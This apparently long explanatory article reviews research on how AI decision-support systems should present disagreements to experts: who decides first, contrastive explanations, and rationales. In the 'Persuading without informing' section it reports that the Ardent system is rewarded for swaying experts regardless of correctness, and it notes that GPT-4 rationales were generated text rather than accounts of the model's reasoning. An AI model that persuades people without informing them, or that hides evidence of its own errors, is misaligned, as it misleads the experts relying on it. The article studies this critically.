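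In the published protocol, the machine goes first, and the doctor gives the theorem's "first number" after seeing the machine's. A doctor who simply repeats the number of a well-calibrated machine is also well calibrated. The two then agree at once and the theorem holds, but the patient's reaction to touch never affects the result. The mathematics is the same for both sides, so the doctor could go first instead. The guarantee would then compare the final number with the doctor's unaided estimate.

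### Do numbers work better than decisions?

An expert who answers "flu" may think it 55% or 95% likely, and a machine with weak evidence for a cold should respond differently in each case. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial problem in which this difference matters. Two parties that exchanged exact probabilities eventually combined everything they knew, while parties that exchanged only decisions kept repeating the first decision and, in one version, missed the best one in a quarter of cases.

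They then gave pairs of language-model agents a six-by-six maze and hid half of the map from each agent. For three of the four models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves, and for the fourth it helped only a little. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 mazes to correct the stated probabilities. After four rounds, the models solved at least twice as many mazes with the corrected probabilities as with the original ones.

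Part of this gain came from the layout of the mazes, where 97% of the correct moves went down or right. A simple rule that replaced any preference for up or left worked about as well as the correction program for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5.

Shi and colleagues also let two of the models pass on their full responses, including their reasoning, and the success rate fell almost to zero. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map, so the mazes were not too hard for it. At least between language models, a long explanation can evidently be less useful to the recipient than a few well-calibrated numbers.

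The study also shows how software might correct for a machine that gives way too easily. Shi and colleagues describe the distorted number as

reported = 0.5 + c · (p − 0.5) + λ · (q − 0.5)

Here p is the machine's honest estimate after considering the other side's number, q is that number, c measures over- or underconfidence, and λ measures the pull towards the other side. If the doctor reports 90% for flu and the machine's honest estimate is 40%, then with c = 1 and λ = 0.5 the machine reports 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.2, or 60%, which changes its answer from "not flu" to "flu". Software that has learned c and λ from past cases can recover the 40%, provided that the pull is stable and the machine's report still depends on its own estimate. In tests with small networks that the researchers had distorted in this way, a correction that used both sides' numbers restored nearly all of the lost performance.

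A system that exchanges numbers would still need to compare the reasons after the numbers agree, because correcting the numbers cannot expose a bad reason behind a good estimate. If the doctor and the machine both report 70% for flu, the exchange ends immediately, even if the doctor relied on the fever and the machine on the clinic.

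## What should the machine tell the expert when it disagrees?

When a doctor diagnoses flu and the classifier predicts a cold, the doctor will want to know why it predicted a cold rather than flu. A list of all the findings that support a cold may not answer this, because many of them may fit flu just as well.

### "Why your decision and not mine?"

People who ask why something happened usually have in mind an alternative that they expected. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms "fact" for the outcome that needs explaining and "foil" for the alternative. In decision support, the fact is the machine's decision, even if that decision is wrong.

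Buçinca and colleagues give the example of Natalie, a fictional 62-year-old who gets little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. The machine recommends pilates. Its "unilateral" explanation lists everything in favour of pilates: it suits Natalie's fitness, builds strength and flexibility, and usually takes place indoors in a group. Someone who would have chosen resistance training learns little from most of this list. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

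Software can find this difference by scoring both exercises on each consideration. These scores are invented.

| Consideration | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable intensity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Building muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Indoors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In a group | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column comes from the formula

differenceᵢ = wᵢ · gᵢ(fact) − wᵢ · gᵢ(foil)

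where gᵢ measures how well an exercise suits Natalie on consideration i, and wᵢ is the weight of that consideration. The explanation leaves out the rows with a difference of zero. Positive differences favour the machine's choice and negative ones favour the person's. If the person had suggested jogging outdoors, the "indoors" row would no longer be zero, and the explanation would have to mention it. The recommendation would still be pilates.

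A counterfactual is a related kind of explanation that describes how the patient would have to differ for the decision to change. For example, Goldberg and colleagues' software reports that flu would require a temperature of about 101.5 °F. The explanation for Natalie instead compares two decisions about her as she is. The two kinds of explanation are harder to distinguish when only two decisions are possible.

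Many programs that produce contrastive explanations use their own second choice as the foil. If a classifier gave a patient 0.5 for a cold, 0.4 for an allergy and 0.1 for flu, such a program would explain why the patient does not have an allergy, even though the doctor never suspected one. When the expert has already recorded a decision, that decision is the right foil, and the expert's reasons show where the explanation should begin. If a trainer chose resistance training "because it builds muscle", the explanation should address muscle building first.

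A contrast shows only how the machine scores the two options. If the machine gives flexibility too much weight, the explanation will present that mistake as a reason.

### Why the two sides disagree

The most useful message depends on the cause of the disagreement. The table shows five causes, with an invented example and message for each.

| Cause | Example | Message |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong or uncertain input | The doctor graded mild chest discomfort as strong | "Please check the chest discomfort." |
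| Information that only one side has | The doctor has not opened a recent test result | "A flu test on Monday was negative." |
| Different weights on the same evidence | The doctor gives the headache more weight than the machine does | "Of 200 tested patients with these findings, 60 had flu." |
| Different costs of error | Both put the chance of flu at 20%, but only the doctor would treat it | "The estimates agree. The treatment thresholds differ." |
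| A case unlike the training data | The patient has a rare immune disorder | "Few earlier patients resemble this one, so the machine's answer may be unreliable." |

Software can detect some of these causes better than others. The stability test can show that a decision depends on the grade of the chest discomfort, but only the doctor can find out whether the grade is wrong.

When the disagreement may come from missing information, the software can check what the record contains and log which results the doctor has opened, but it has no access to what the doctor saw or heard in the room. A recorded reason that matches no field in the data, such as "looks very pale", is a clue to what the software is missing. The machine's answer then leaves out something the doctor considered important, and the software should point this out instead of defending the answer.

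The software can detect that the doctor and the machine use different weights by comparing their past decisions, as in the work on social judgement. The message in the table also needs test results to support it, which a machine trained only on this doctor's diagnoses lacks.

A difference in costs can look like a difference about the patient. Let M be the harm of leaving a case of flu untreated and F the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of flu exceeds

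F / (F + M)

A doctor who considers a missed case of flu nine times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment should treat when the chance of flu is above 10%. A classifier that outputs the more likely label counts both errors equally, so its threshold is 50%. If the doctor and the machine both put the chance of flu at 20%, the doctor treats and the machine outputs "no flu", even though their estimates are the same. The software can detect this only if the doctor records a probability as well as a decision. More evidence about headaches would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept.

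The software can detect unfamiliar cases by measuring their distance from the training data, as Gaussian processes do. *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) suggests telling the expert when the training data contained few similar cases, so that a doubtful prediction does not sway an expert who is right. But the software will miss a case that is unusual only in a way nobody recorded.

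A disagreement can have several causes at once. It makes sense to check for an unfamiliar case first, since that undermines anything else the machine could say. The software then usually has to choose a message without knowing who is right, which Chan and colleagues call a very challenging problem. The message "Please check the chest discomfort" can help whether the expert or the machine is wrong. An argument for a cold helps only if the patient has a cold, or if the argument is so weak that it reveals the machine's error.

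### An experiment with predicted foils

Most decision-support systems do not ask for the person's decision first. Buçinca and colleagues therefore tested whether software could predict the foil instead. They recruited 800 people online and analysed the results of 628. Participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people like Natalie.

The researchers built two models with the same formula but different weights. For the expert model, a kinesiologist among the co-authors picked the best exercises for a series of fictional people. Each pick implied several comparisons, such as "pilates is better than boxing for this person", and a classifier found the weights that best reproduced them. The human model learned its weights the same way from laypeople's unaided choices. The exercise this model ranked highest, excluding the machine's recommendation, became the foil, which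 the screen presented as what "many people" would choose. GPT-4 turned the differences between the two exercises into a short text.

The researchers simulated the machine so that they could control its errors. It gave the expert model's answer in 10 of 14 tasks (71.4%). In the other four, it recommended the mistake laypeople were most likely to make, and the foil was their next most likely mistake.

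Each participant completed five tasks alone, 14 tasks under one of five conditions, and five more alone. The table shows the results of the final five tasks, adjusted for each participant's score on the first five, and how often participants chose the machine's recommendation when it was wrong.

| Condition | Correct in the final test | Chose the machine's wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 32% | – |
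| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, after the person's own decision | 43% | 59% |

People who had seen predicted foils did significantly better in the final test than those who had seen unilateral explanations. The gain was eight percentage points, or 0.4 of a question out of five. During the 14 tasks, the two groups were about as accurate as each other, choosing correctly 56% of the time with predicted foils and 58% with unilateral explanations. The advantage of predicted over random foils was only marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this is because even a random exercise was often a reasonable choice.

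Participants who decided first received an explanation that addressed their actual choice, but their result of 43% did not differ significantly from the results for unilateral explanations or predicted foils, so the experiment does not show whether a person's real decision makes a better foil than a predicted one. The decide-first group's accuracy during the 14 tasks was 57%. This group also saw fewer contrasts, because participants who had already chosen the machine's exercise received a unilateral explanation.

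Deciding first did not protect people from the machine's errors either. Buçinca and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had decided before seeing a unilateral explanation. They suspect that people are persuaded more by an explanation of why their own choice is worse than by a unilateral one.

The 58% overstates the machine's influence, because its wrong recommendations were popular mistakes that some participants would have made anyway. Accuracy on those tasks, which was 14% with the machine and 29% without it, is a better measure. The researchers also excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but they describe this rule only for the groups that had the machine's help. The exclusions may overstate those groups' performance relative to the group that worked alone, but they matter less for the comparison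 between types of explanation.

The participants were laypeople and took the final test immediately afterwards, so Buçinca and colleagues do not know whether experts would learn in the same way or whether the gain lasts. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking gained more from predicted foils, reaching 52% in the final test, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

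### Four ways to deliver the message

The simplest message gives the machine's decision with its reasons. It is quick to read and can answer the doctor's question directly. It suits a dispute about weights, where the doctor needs to see both decisions to judge the argument. But a fluent argument can make a wrong answer harder to catch. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of a machine's errors after reading its explanation, but 37.5% when they saw only its estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. However, in a revised analysis, the differences between the study's four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the researchers concluded that no single kind works best everywhere. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt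 clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that explanations appeared to do more harm than good in some situations in a study of skin images with primary care physicians and laypeople.

Software can instead point to a doubtful input and withhold its verdict, as in Goldberg and colleagues' dialogue. Nobody has compared that dialogue with a plain verdict in a controlled trial, but Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people learned from explanations that came without a recommendation. They propose explanations that mention only a consideration the person may have overlooked, such as that cardio helps with weight loss. This approach would also suit cases where the doctor has not opened a test result. It works less well when the dispute is about how much a finding should count, because a doctor who has already considered the patient's temperature gains nothing from a reminder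 of it.

The machine can ask a question to get information that only the expert has and that no argument of its own could reveal. For example, "Is there anything about this patient that the record leaves out?" may bring up pallor that explains the whole disagreement. Answering takes time, though, and the students in Bontempelli and colleagues' trial left most of the app's questions unanswered. Buçinca and colleagues count explanations framed as questions among the designs meant to make people think harder, and note that such designs often take longer or are less pleasant to use.

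In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller (not Perry Miller, who built ATTENDING) proposed another approach called evaluative AI. The software sets out the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. For the patient with a temperature of 100.6 °F, it might list the headache as evidence for flu and the stuffy nose as evidence against it, then do the same for a cold and an allergy. The doctor can start from their own hypothesis and check it against the evidence. A doctor who has overlooked the stuffy nose can see it in the list without being told to change the diagnosis.

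Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment on fact-checking that supports this approach. People followed a language model's wrong answers less often when they saw reasons why a claim might be true and reasons why it might be false. Showing two options did not have this effect in Buçinca and colleagues' own experiment, possibly because the foil was also wrong whenever the machine was wrong. Evidence for a cold and for an allergy will not help a doctor whose patient has flu, so the machine has to show evidence for every plausible diagnosis.

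Balanced evidence also lets an expert pick out whatever supports their first decision. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) raises this problem for companies that use AI to summarize customers' reactions to a new product. The software has no stake in the product, but managers can easily quote the favourable parts of a fluent summary. The paper reports no known direct evidence on whether such summaries reduce or worsen this bias. An expert who has just committed to a diagnosis may face the same temptation.

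A system could combine these messages by first showing a question about a doubtful finding, then the evidence, and then its verdict only if the doctor still disagrees. None of the experiments above compares all four messages on the same cases, so the best order is still a matter of judgement.

### Persuading without informing

An explanation can change an expert's mind without giving any information about which decision is right. Chan and colleagues' system, Ardent, has this problem built into its goal. The expert first states an intended decision, and the machine then proposes its own. Ardent shows one explanation after another until the expert stops and makes a final decision. It learns which kinds of explanation work best for that person, and it counts an explanation as successful when the final decision matches the machine's.

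Ardent assumes that an explanation e changes the expert's belief in each decision a as follows:

new belief(a) ∝ old belief(a) · q(e, a)

The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The number q measures how well the expert thinks the explanation fits the decision. Suppose a doctor believes there is a 70% chance of flu and a 30% chance of a cold, and the machine proposes a cold. A list of features with a q of 0.4 for flu and 0.6 for a cold would raise the doctor's belief in a cold from 30% to 0.18 / (0.28 + 0.18), or 39%. A display of similar patients with a q of 0.2 for flu and 0.8 for a cold would raise it from 30% to 0.24 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 63%. Ardent would show the similar patients first, because that display has the higher q for a cold.

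The software is not given q in advance and never asks the doctor for it. It keeps many guesses about the values and gives more weight to those that predicted the doctor's final decisions well. For each new case, it draws one guess according to these weights and acts as if it were true, so it occasionally tries explanations whose effect is still uncertain.

This procedure doesn't use the correct diagnosis, so it rewards Ardent equally for persuading a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis and for correcting a wrong one. Chan and colleagues try to limit manipulation by allowing only explanations that reveal something about the model, so that a doctor can spot a nonsensical prediction. But an explanation that exposes a nonsensical prediction leads the doctor to reject the machine's answer, so Ardent would learn to show it less. Chan and colleagues report that Ardent consistently outperformed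 competing systems in simulations and in a study of people classifying images. Persuasion can improve results when the machine is usually right, but it doesn't protect doctors when the machine is wrong. Where test results later become available, a better goal would reward changes from a wrong decision to a right one and penalize the reverse.

A field experiment shows that a system can persuade people without learning to persuade them. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. In a health competition, 72 experts and 156 other screeners judged which of 48 entries should advance. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: working without AI, seeing GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and seeing the recommendation with a written rationale.

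Screeners who saw a recommendation were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. When GPT-4 based its recommendation on subjective criteria, adding a rationale made screeners follow it 12 points more often. For objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference, perhaps because screeners could check the facts themselves. Expert screeners were as easily swayed as the others. The rationales were plausible text that GPT-4 had generated to go with its recommendations, not records of how it had reached them.

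The effect on quality became clearer in later versions of the study. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, found that recommendations beat unaided screening with or without rationales, but that rationales brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a 2026 revision in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. Rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced, and to overrule fewer of GPT-4's mistakes.

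Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that four experts set the standard for a correct decision, and that screeners agreed with about 75% of the recommendations whether or not they came with a rationale, compared with 54% for screeners who worked without AI. The rationales therefore did harm mainly by making rejections more convincing. This matters in a first round of screening, where losing a good idea may be worse than taking a second look at a bad one. The four experts could also be wrong about which entries would succeed.

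In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman offers a way to separate information from persuasion. An explanation has value if it helps a person learn something about the true state of the world, such as whether the patient has flu. A well-calibrated probability does this directly. A list of important features adds nothing for a perfect reasoner, who could already extract everything relevant from the case. But it can help a real doctor, who may notice that the machine uses a finding differently and look at that finding again.

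The difference shows up in which answers the expert accepts. In the earlier example, the doctor is right for 95% of patients and the machine for 85%. When they disagree, the machine is right in about 23 of every 100 cases. The acceptance rates below are invented.

| Type of explanation | Accepts when the machine is right | Accepts when the machine is wrong | Correct final decisions per 100 disagreements |
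|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 68 |
| Persuasive | 80% | 50% | 57 |
| Informative | 80% | 10% | 88 |

The persuasive explanation makes the doctor accept more of the machine's answers, both right and wrong. Decisions get worse because the machine is usually wrong when it disagrees with the doctor. The informative explanation helps the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones. A hospital that measured only how often doctors accepted correct advice would rate the two explanations equally.

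Hullman also recommends checking, before designing an explanation, whether the data on each case could improve on people's own predictions. If not, even a perfect explanation of the data would not help much. This check requires predictions that people made without the machine, which an expert-first system already collects.

### What experts and beginners say they want

Experts who make the final decision want explanations that help them check the machine's answer. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who used decision software at work, including six physicians. The physicians had the final say and needed help verifying the software's suggestions. Bank employees had to tell customers about loan decisions the software had made, so they wanted explanations and alternatives they could pass on. A doctor who has already recorded a diagnosis is closer to the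 physicians, so a polished paragraph with nothing to verify would not meet the doctor's need.

Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they would prefer explanations that compare the machine's suggestion with standards of care. An expert-first system could show the relevant guideline as a third option, beside the doctor's decision and the machine's. The doctor could then see when their own decision follows the guideline and the machine's does not.

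The evidence on beginners is less direct. The participants in the exercise experiment were laypeople rather than trainees, and they rated their experience instead of describing what they wanted. Those who received a contrastive explanation after making their own decision felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the machine than those who received one before deciding. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this, because a machine that comments on every finished decision can seem like a micromanager.

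How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, and those who enjoyed the task more had learned very slightly less. A training programme that chose explanations by asking trainees which they liked could therefore easily pick the wrong ones.

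## Does deciding first lead to better decisions?

Experts who decide before seeing the machine's answer are less likely to adopt its errors, but also less likely to correct their own. For example, a doctor who sees the machine's diagnosis of a cold before examining a patient with flu may adopt it. A doctor who has already entered "flu" is more likely to keep that diagnosis, whether the patient has flu or a cold.

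### Weighing the two effects

In the earlier example of a doctor who is right about 95% of patients and a machine that is right about 85%, only the doctor is right for 14.25% of patients and only the machine for 4.25%. Suppose that deciding first makes the doctor 10 percentage points less likely to adopt the machine's answer when they disagree. Per 100 patients, the doctor then copies about 1.4 fewer of the machine's errors and misses about 0.4 more of its corrections, a net gain of one correct diagnosis. If the two accuracies were swapped, deciding first would result in one fewer correct diagnosis instead.

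In general, if deciding first lowers the acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount d, then

gain from deciding first = d · (expert's accuracy − machine's accuracy)

This holds even if the errors are not independent, because the difference between the two kinds of disagreement always equals the difference in accuracy. It no longer holds if deciding first helps the expert tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones. Advocates of the expert-first order hope it does, so an experiment should measure how often experts accept the machine's answers separately for right and wrong answers.

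### Early experiments

AIDA, a critiquing system, helped medical technologists identify antibodies in blood samples. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who used it with others who had no decision support. Those who used AIDA misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four test cases (p < 0.000005). Criticism of a person's own work can evidently help a great deal, but a program that simply gave the answer might have helped as much.

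Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, gives a reason to expect deciding first to make a difference: users of an ordinary advice program have to accept or reject a solution they did not help produce and may not fully understand.

Later researchers compared the two orders directly, mostly with laypeople. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", designing software so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. The software may require a first decision, show advice only on request or make people wait for it. People who decided first relied less on wrong advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) report in *Who Goes First?* that such designs improved performance but took more time. They also cite an experiment in which deciding first brought only marginal gains, and one of their own in which the order made no detectable difference.

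### Veterinary radiologists

Fogliato and colleagues then ran the comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the machine's answers with the X-ray, and the other eight saw them only after recording their own. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had previously labelled the image reported it.

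The machine-first group agreed with the machine on 91% of findings and the expert-first group on 89%. The machine-first group was 91% accurate and the expert-first group 90%, a difference that chance could explain. The machine alone was 94% accurate. Only 7% of the findings were present, so marking every finding as absent would have been 93% accurate.

The results for findings on which radiologists seldom disagree show both effects of the order.

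| | Machine-first | Expert-first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the machine was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the machine was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Deciding first improved results by four points when the machine was wrong and worsened them by two when it was right. At those rates, deciding first would improve results overall only if the machine were right less than two-thirds of the time, and this machine was right far more often. The threshold is rough because the groups were small and the 66% has a standard error of four points.

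A visible flag can also influence what an expert reports. The interface put a red triangle next to any finding for which the machine's confidence was at least 60%. The machine-first group reported 20% of the findings just below this threshold and 48% of those just above it. In the expert-first group, the share rose from 25% to 40%. That group hardly changed its answers after seeing the triangles, so its 15-point rise must mostly reflect differences between the findings themselves. The triangle may therefore account for about 13 points of the machine-first group's 28-point rise. It had little influence on life-threatening findings. The machine-first group reported 67% of those the machine flagged, and the expert-first group reported 65%.

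The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of the ones that differed from the machine's. Compared with the other group, they rated the machine as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

### Students and songs

Goldberg and colleagues tested their proposal with college students, who listened to ten-second fragments of songs and chose the band from four options. The students then saw the machine's choice and answered again. When the machine's choice differed from theirs, they switched to it 39.9% of the time.

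In 76 cases, the student's final answer was neither their first choice nor the machine's. Goldberg and colleagues emphasize that when the machine was wrong, 40 of 45 such answers were right. The other 31 came when the machine was right, so all were wrong. Overall, 53% of the 76 answers were right. In a survey of 67 students, 40 said they had sometimes chosen a third option. Of the 38 who gave a reason, 63% said they had tried to work out why the computer had made its choice. Disagreement can therefore prompt people to reconsider rather than simply choose a side, although the result is not always better.

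To compare the two orders, the researchers gave 42 other students 12 songs each, six in each order, with a machine that was right 66.7% of the time. They report accuracy of 77.8% for the machine-first order and 79.8% for the expert-first order (p = 0.351). In the same sentence, they also give 74.2% for the machine-first order without explaining the discrepancy.

With 252 answers for each order, a simple test gives p ≈ 0.59 for 77.8% against 79.8%, p ≈ 0.14 for 74.2% against 79.8%, and p ≈ 0.35 for 74.2% against 77.8%. The printed p-value may therefore belong to a different pair of figures from the one it follows. The 74.2% could also be the accuracy of the students' first answers, before they saw the machine's. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the experiment detected no effect of the order, whichever two figures are compared.

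### Physicians and a language model

Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues had more to gain from the model. Two doctors graded each answer on its diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The expert-first group scored 75% before seeing the model's opinion and 82% after. The machine-first group scored 85%, and the model alone averaged 87%.

The three-point difference between the orders could be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of deciding first to 7.6 points against it. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the machine-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference (p = 0.026).

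The physicians who decided first still took the model's opinion into account. After they read it, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

The trial did not isolate the effect of deciding first, because the model had received these physicians' answers and often repeated them. In 10% of the expert-first cases, the model also failed to display the planned comparison of the two analyses.

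### How often people change their minds

The veterinary radiologists were unusually stubborn, but people in many fields hold on to their first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten data sets, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and news headlines. When the machine disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time if the machine was right, and kept the correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

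People adopted 34% of the machine's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so they were somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad. But the machine correctly contradicted the person in about 21 of every 100 cases and wrongly in about 13, so the corrections people missed outnumbered the errors they avoided.

*Beyond AI advice* compares decisions made with advice to independent decisions. It does not test whether deciding before seeing the advice works better than seeing the advice first. In some of its data sets, people gave a first answer before seeing the advice, while in others, separate groups decided with and without advice. The 34% is an estimate across all ten data sets, and the rate may vary widely between tasks.

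Trivia experts were far more willing to change their answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players competed in a tournament in teams that agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion, and bad suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. Good advice may be easier to recognize in trivia than in medicine, because a player who has forgotten a name often knows it is right on hearing it, while hearing "malignant" doesn't help a doctor tell whether the diagnosis is correct.

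The teams did much worse when one of the AI systems repeated their own wrong answer, failing to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. A language model that copies a doctor's diagnosis could give the same false reassurance. Teams that saw explanations citing specific clues in the question gave up wrong answers 12% more often. Teams also found the correct answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither they nor the AI systems had it at first.

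### Withholding some of the advice

People may also reject good advice because they are tired of evaluating it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are more likely to accept a machine's advice if it sometimes gives none. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest or which credit card to choose. Participants recorded an answer before each piece of advice and never learned whether they or the machine had been right.

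One group received the machine's advice on every task, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four. The researchers had chosen those two tasks at random, but had told this group that the machine would advise only when it judged its input useful. Both groups received advice on the last two tasks, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

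| Self-rated expertise | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of withholding advice differed significantly between these two groups, although the decline among participants less confident in their expertise could be due to chance. The confident participants also reported less mental effort when the machine sometimes withheld advice, which may explain why they became more receptive.

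A higher acceptance rate did not always mean better decisions, because each task had two equally good options, and if a participant had already chosen one, the machine recommended the other. The group that always received advice also got two extra recommendations of this kind in the middle of the session, so its confident members may have grown tired of pointless objections rather than of advice in general. However, an exploratory analysis suggests that withholding advice helped confident participants accept it when it would improve their decision.

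The "experts" were online participants who rated their own financial skills highly, so the result may not extend to physicians. It is still a reason to limit how often an expert-first system disputes a decision, even when each objection would be correct.

### Letting a second person decide

A system can refer the decision to someone else instead of trying to make the first expert more receptive. Berger and colleagues call their version the hybrid confirmation tree.

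1. A person and the machine decide the case independently.
2. If they agree, their decision is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Suppose people have accuracy h, the machine has accuracy m and all errors are independent. The tree is right when the first person and the machine are both right, or when just one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

accuracy of the tree = h · m + h · (1 − m) · h + (1 − h) · m · h

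If the first person instead sees the machine's answer and chooses again, the formula becomes

accuracy with advice = h · m + h · (1 − m) · r + (1 − h) · m · t

Here r is how often the person resists wrong advice, and t is how often the person adopts right advice. Advice depends on the first person being good at judging the machine, whereas the tree requires a second person who is good at diagnosing patients. If h and m are both 85%, the tree is right 93.9% of the time. At the same h and m, with the rates that Berger and colleagues found (r = 0.80 and t = 0.34), advice is right 86.8% of the time.

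In practice, people often err on the same cases as the machine, so their errors are not independent. Across the ten data sets, the second person sided with the machine on average 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. The table applies these averages to the 34 disagreements in every 100 cases.

| Who settles the disagreement | Correct decisions out of 34 |
|---|---|
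| The first person always keeps their answer | 13.0 |
| The first person decides after seeing the machine's answer | 17.5 |
| A second person decides | 21.0 |
| The machine always prevails | 21.0 |

On average, a second person does no better in these disagreements than always following the machine would, but the results vary widely by task. In judging the sentiment of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the machine 84%, so always following the machine would have made the decisions worse. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the machine 87%, so a second person was little better than chance.

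Across all ten data sets, the tree was 4.45 points more accurate than advice, with gains from 0.2 to 6.6 points. In the 16 comparisons in which the machine explained its advice, the tree did better in 11, about equally well in two, and worse in three, all involving the hotel reviews.

The tree's benefit depends on the second person, who settles disagreements. People with low unaided accuracy did 17 points better in the tree than with advice when that person was a strong performer, but one point worse when that person was also a weak performer. Hospitals could therefore have trainees decide first and senior doctors settle the disagreements.

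Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, compare the procedure with a majority vote of three people. The tree in effect replaces one voter with the machine, so it does better when the machine is more accurate than the average person and its errors are not too similar to people's. In six data sets, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate than the vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. Builders can also adjust the machine to favour false alarms over missed cases, or the reverse, which is hard to do with a human voter.

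These results combine decisions that people had made separately, so nobody gave a second opinion in a live dispute. Knowing that a case is disputed might make the second person more careful or more hesitant. The tree also takes the final decision away from the first expert, who may know something that isn't in the record. The software could pass the first expert's reasons to the second, but then the second opinion would not be independent.

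### Agreement is not accuracy

An expert-first system can bring experts closer together without making them more accurate. Leiby, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *iSight*, asked eight pathologists to grade the staining of 200 tissue images before and after seeing a machine's assessment. On the images with reference labels, the machine was more accurate than the pathologists' first answers:

| What they graded | Pathologists, first answer | iSight |
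|---|---|---|
| Location of the stain | 68% | 79% |
| Intensity | 57% | 70% |
| Quantity | 52% | 68% |

After seeing the machine's assessment, the pathologists agreed with one another more. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on these images and from 0.74 to 0.76 on a second set. Their decisions plausibly improved, given the machine's higher accuracy, but kappa would also rise if all eight pathologists copied the same wrong answer. Looking at the images a second time may also have helped, but there was no comparison group that looked twice without the machine.

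Growing agreement is even harder to interpret when the machine goes first. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The software moved suspicious scans to the front of the queue and marked them with an orange alert. Over the whole period, the radiologists confirmed 84% of the clots the software flagged and agreed with 97% of its negative results.

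The radiologists rejected 30% of the machine's alerts in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. Nobody can tell which from these records, because the radiologists could see the alert while they read the scan and their unaided diagnoses were never stored. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the alerts while others accepted almost all.

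Later scans do not settle who was right either. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the machine had not flagged. In 54% of these repeat scans, the radiologist and the machine agreed that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a repeat scan, and they were probably not typical.

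### When the order helps, and what it costs

The three direct comparisons above fit the idea that the better order depends on who is more accurate.

| Experiment | Person alone | Machine alone | Expert-first | Machine-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and songs | 66–74% | 67% | 79.8% | 77.8% |
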